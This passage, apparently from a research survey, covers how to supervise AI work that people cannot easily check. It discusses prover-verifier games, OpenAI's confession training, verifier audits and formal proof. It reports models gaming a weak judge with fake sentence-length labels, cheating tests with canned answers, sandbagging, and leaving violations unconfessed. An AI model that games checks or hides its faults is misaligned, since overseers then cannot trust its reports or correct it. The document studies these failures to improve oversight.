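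The method lowers accuracy, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. According to Kim and Lee (2026), the solver reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for one trained only for correctness. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, they try to avoid this loss by first training a solver only to be right, then freezing it and training a separate "translator" to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier can check them, while keeping the same answers. With a 7-billion-parameter solver, accuracy was 57.0% before translation and 56.9% after. The ordinary game reached only 22.3% in their set-up, perhaps partly because their solver had no room to reason before writing its solution.

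Kim and Lee did not test their translations on people. A translation also might not follow the reasoning that produced the answer. This is harmless if the reader only wants to know whether the answer is right, but it could mislead a reader who wants to know why the solver chose it.

Neither study advances the third step of the supervision argument. The verifier needs correctness labels in every round, so it can train only on checkable problems. The method also trains a solver to write convincing wrong solutions, which is useful for testing people and verifiers, but a developer would not want that solver in a product.

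### Training a model to report its own failings

OpenAI has tried to reduce misreports by training models to write what it calls confessions. After a model answers, a system message asks it to list every instruction the answer should have followed, judge whether it followed each one, and state any doubts. A separate reward model scores this report only for honesty. The score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated keeps the reward from cheating and can get more by admitting it.

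OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a test of this training on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. In evaluations designed to provoke violations, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If a model broke its instructions in 20% of cases, a rate of 4.4% would mean that it failed to confess more than a fifth of its violations.

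In one experiment, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge scoring it was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length, and the judge became less able to detect violations. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet they grew more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its violations.

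Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), who work on the method at OpenAI, explain this result in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests 10% of the time, while a trick passes them 50% of the time. The trick then earns more reward on average. In the confession, the judge might also believe a denial 50% of the time, but the model can instead admit the trick and point to the exact line where it cheated. If the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, admitting the trick earns more reward than denying it.

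In general, if a is the chance that the judge rewards a true admission and d is the chance that it rewards a false denial, training favours the truth when

a > d

The problem for supervision is that d rises as the work gets harder to check. The judge can confirm a fault that the model names, but it has to check the whole solution to catch a false "I found no fault". The invented figures below show how the incentive can reverse.

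| Fault | True admission rewarded (a) | False denial rewarded (d) | Report that pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that detects the tests and returns canned answers | 95% | 50% | Admission |
| A subtle gap on page 80 of a proof | 90% | 97% | Denial |

In the second case the judge almost never finds the gap by itself, and sometimes misunderstands a true account of it. A developer could penalise omissions heavily or give the judge much more computing time than the model. Both measures help only if the judge sometimes finds the omission.

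Confessions also do little to reveal mistakes the model has not noticed. OpenAI reports that nearly all failures to confess came from such mistakes or from ambiguous instructions, and very few from an attempt to mislead. If a false belief leads a model to a wrong solution, the same belief will usually lead it to report no problems.

Barak and colleagues report other limits. In a later, improved version, training had little effect on reports about good behaviour, but made the model much more likely to admit that bad behaviour had broken an instruction. On a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly to avoid some consequence, the reports seemed to get worse. In most of these cases, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but left out the motive. They also note that a fixed form may miss faults nobody thought to ask about. They compared confessions with monitors that read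 the model's reasoning before its answer, and in many cases the monitor did worse when given the confession.

The approach is still attractive for two reasons. The judge needs no correctness labels, so a developer can add confessions to all reinforcement learning, not only to special safety tests. The reporting model also still has access to the internal computations that produced its answer, which an outside verifier lacks.

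### What people can still check

Verdicts that are easy to obtain tend to be weak evidence. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 verifiers for robots, found that the signals a model derives from its own computation were the easiest to obtain and the least directly connected to whether the task succeeded. Human verdicts were the closest reference for success and the hardest to obtain. A supervisor of language models faces the same trade-off and has to use limited human time on the checks that reveal the most.

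The simplest method is to have experts grade a random sample of the solutions the verifier accepts. Suppose they grade 300 of 50,000 accepted solutions and find none wrong. If 1% of the accepted solutions were wrong, a sample of 300 would include none of them only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the experts can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. They would need the same sample size if the verifier had accepted 50 million. To be as confident that fewer than 0.1% are wrong, they would have to grade about 3,000 and find no errors.

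An audit of a verifier can go out of date as the solver changes. Egashira and colleagues found that a faulty verifier's error rate at the start of training did not predict how much damage it did, because the solver learned to exploit its faults. A developer who uses verdicts as rewards therefore has to repeat the audit during training. Auditors also make mistakes, as Huang and colleagues found with human-graded proofs, so a disagreement is worth rechecking before counting it as the verifier's error.

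When work is too long for a person to grade, they can check the critique instead, as in meta-verification. This works well for rejections, because checking a reported fault is much easier than finding one. An expert who reads "the lemma on page 12 requires a continuous function, and this one has a jump" can turn to page 12 and look. But to confirm an acceptance, the expert has to read every step. Checking critiques therefore protects correct solutions from false rejection but does little to expose false acceptances, which are the greater danger in supervision.

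Unrelated verifiers can help check acceptances. In Song's experiment, 50 of the 85 errors that the mixed pair found appeared in only one of the two reviews, so a developer could send experts the places where verifiers disagree. The experts would have many remarks to check, since only about 30% of each reviewer's remarks matched a planted error, though some of the others may have been real defects. Agreement between verifiers from different companies is also weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models, which found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors.

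Formal proof is the strongest option because a program such as Lean checks every step, and people have to read only the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof. Some of the major theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 came with machine-checkable versions, so people did not have to rely on a model's verdict on its own proof.

This approach cannot be used for work that nobody can state formally, such as a diagnosis, a policy or a judgement about which experiment to run next. For such work, a supervisor has to rely on audits, critiques and unrelated verifiers.

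### What would change each side's mind

Optimists can point to several results. Verifiers trained on easy problems helped select better solutions to harder ones, and people found it easier to judge solutions written for a weak model. A model given the right incentive admitted faults that its judge would have missed. Optimists can also argue that an imperfect verifier would still be valuable if it removed most bad work.

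Skeptics can answer that all these results come from work that people could grade. A solver and verifier share more errors the more similar they are, and in self-verification they are the same model. The model also has less incentive to report honestly as the judge falls further behind it in ability. A verifier that misses only the errors nobody else can see may be worse than none, because people will trust the answers it passes.

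Researchers could test the two views on problems whose answers arrive later. They would train a verifier on labels from easy mathematics only, then have it judge prose proofs of increasing difficulty, including some that no available expert could grade in a reasonable time. They would seal the verdicts until a formal proof, or a formal refutation of some step, had settled each case. At each level of difficulty, they would then compare the verifier's false acceptance rate on its own wrong proofs with that of the same model before training and that of a model from another family. About 80 wrong proofs at each level would be enough to distinguish a rate of 40% from one of 20%.

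A hopeful researcher should give up the third step if the trained verifier's false acceptance rate rose back to its level before training as the proofs got harder, especially if the unrelated model still caught those errors. A doubter should accept the step if the rate stayed low well past the point where human graders begin to fail, and if the verifier also caught errors that the unrelated model missed.

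Confessions need a separate test, in which researchers plant faults, or tempt the model to cut corners, in tasks where they can detect every violation but the judge detects fewer and fewer. If the share of confessed violations remained steady when the judge could find hardly any by itself, the doubters' argument about incentives would be much weaker. If the share fell along with the judge's ability, confessions would help with faults that a good judge could have found anyway, but would help little with the rest.
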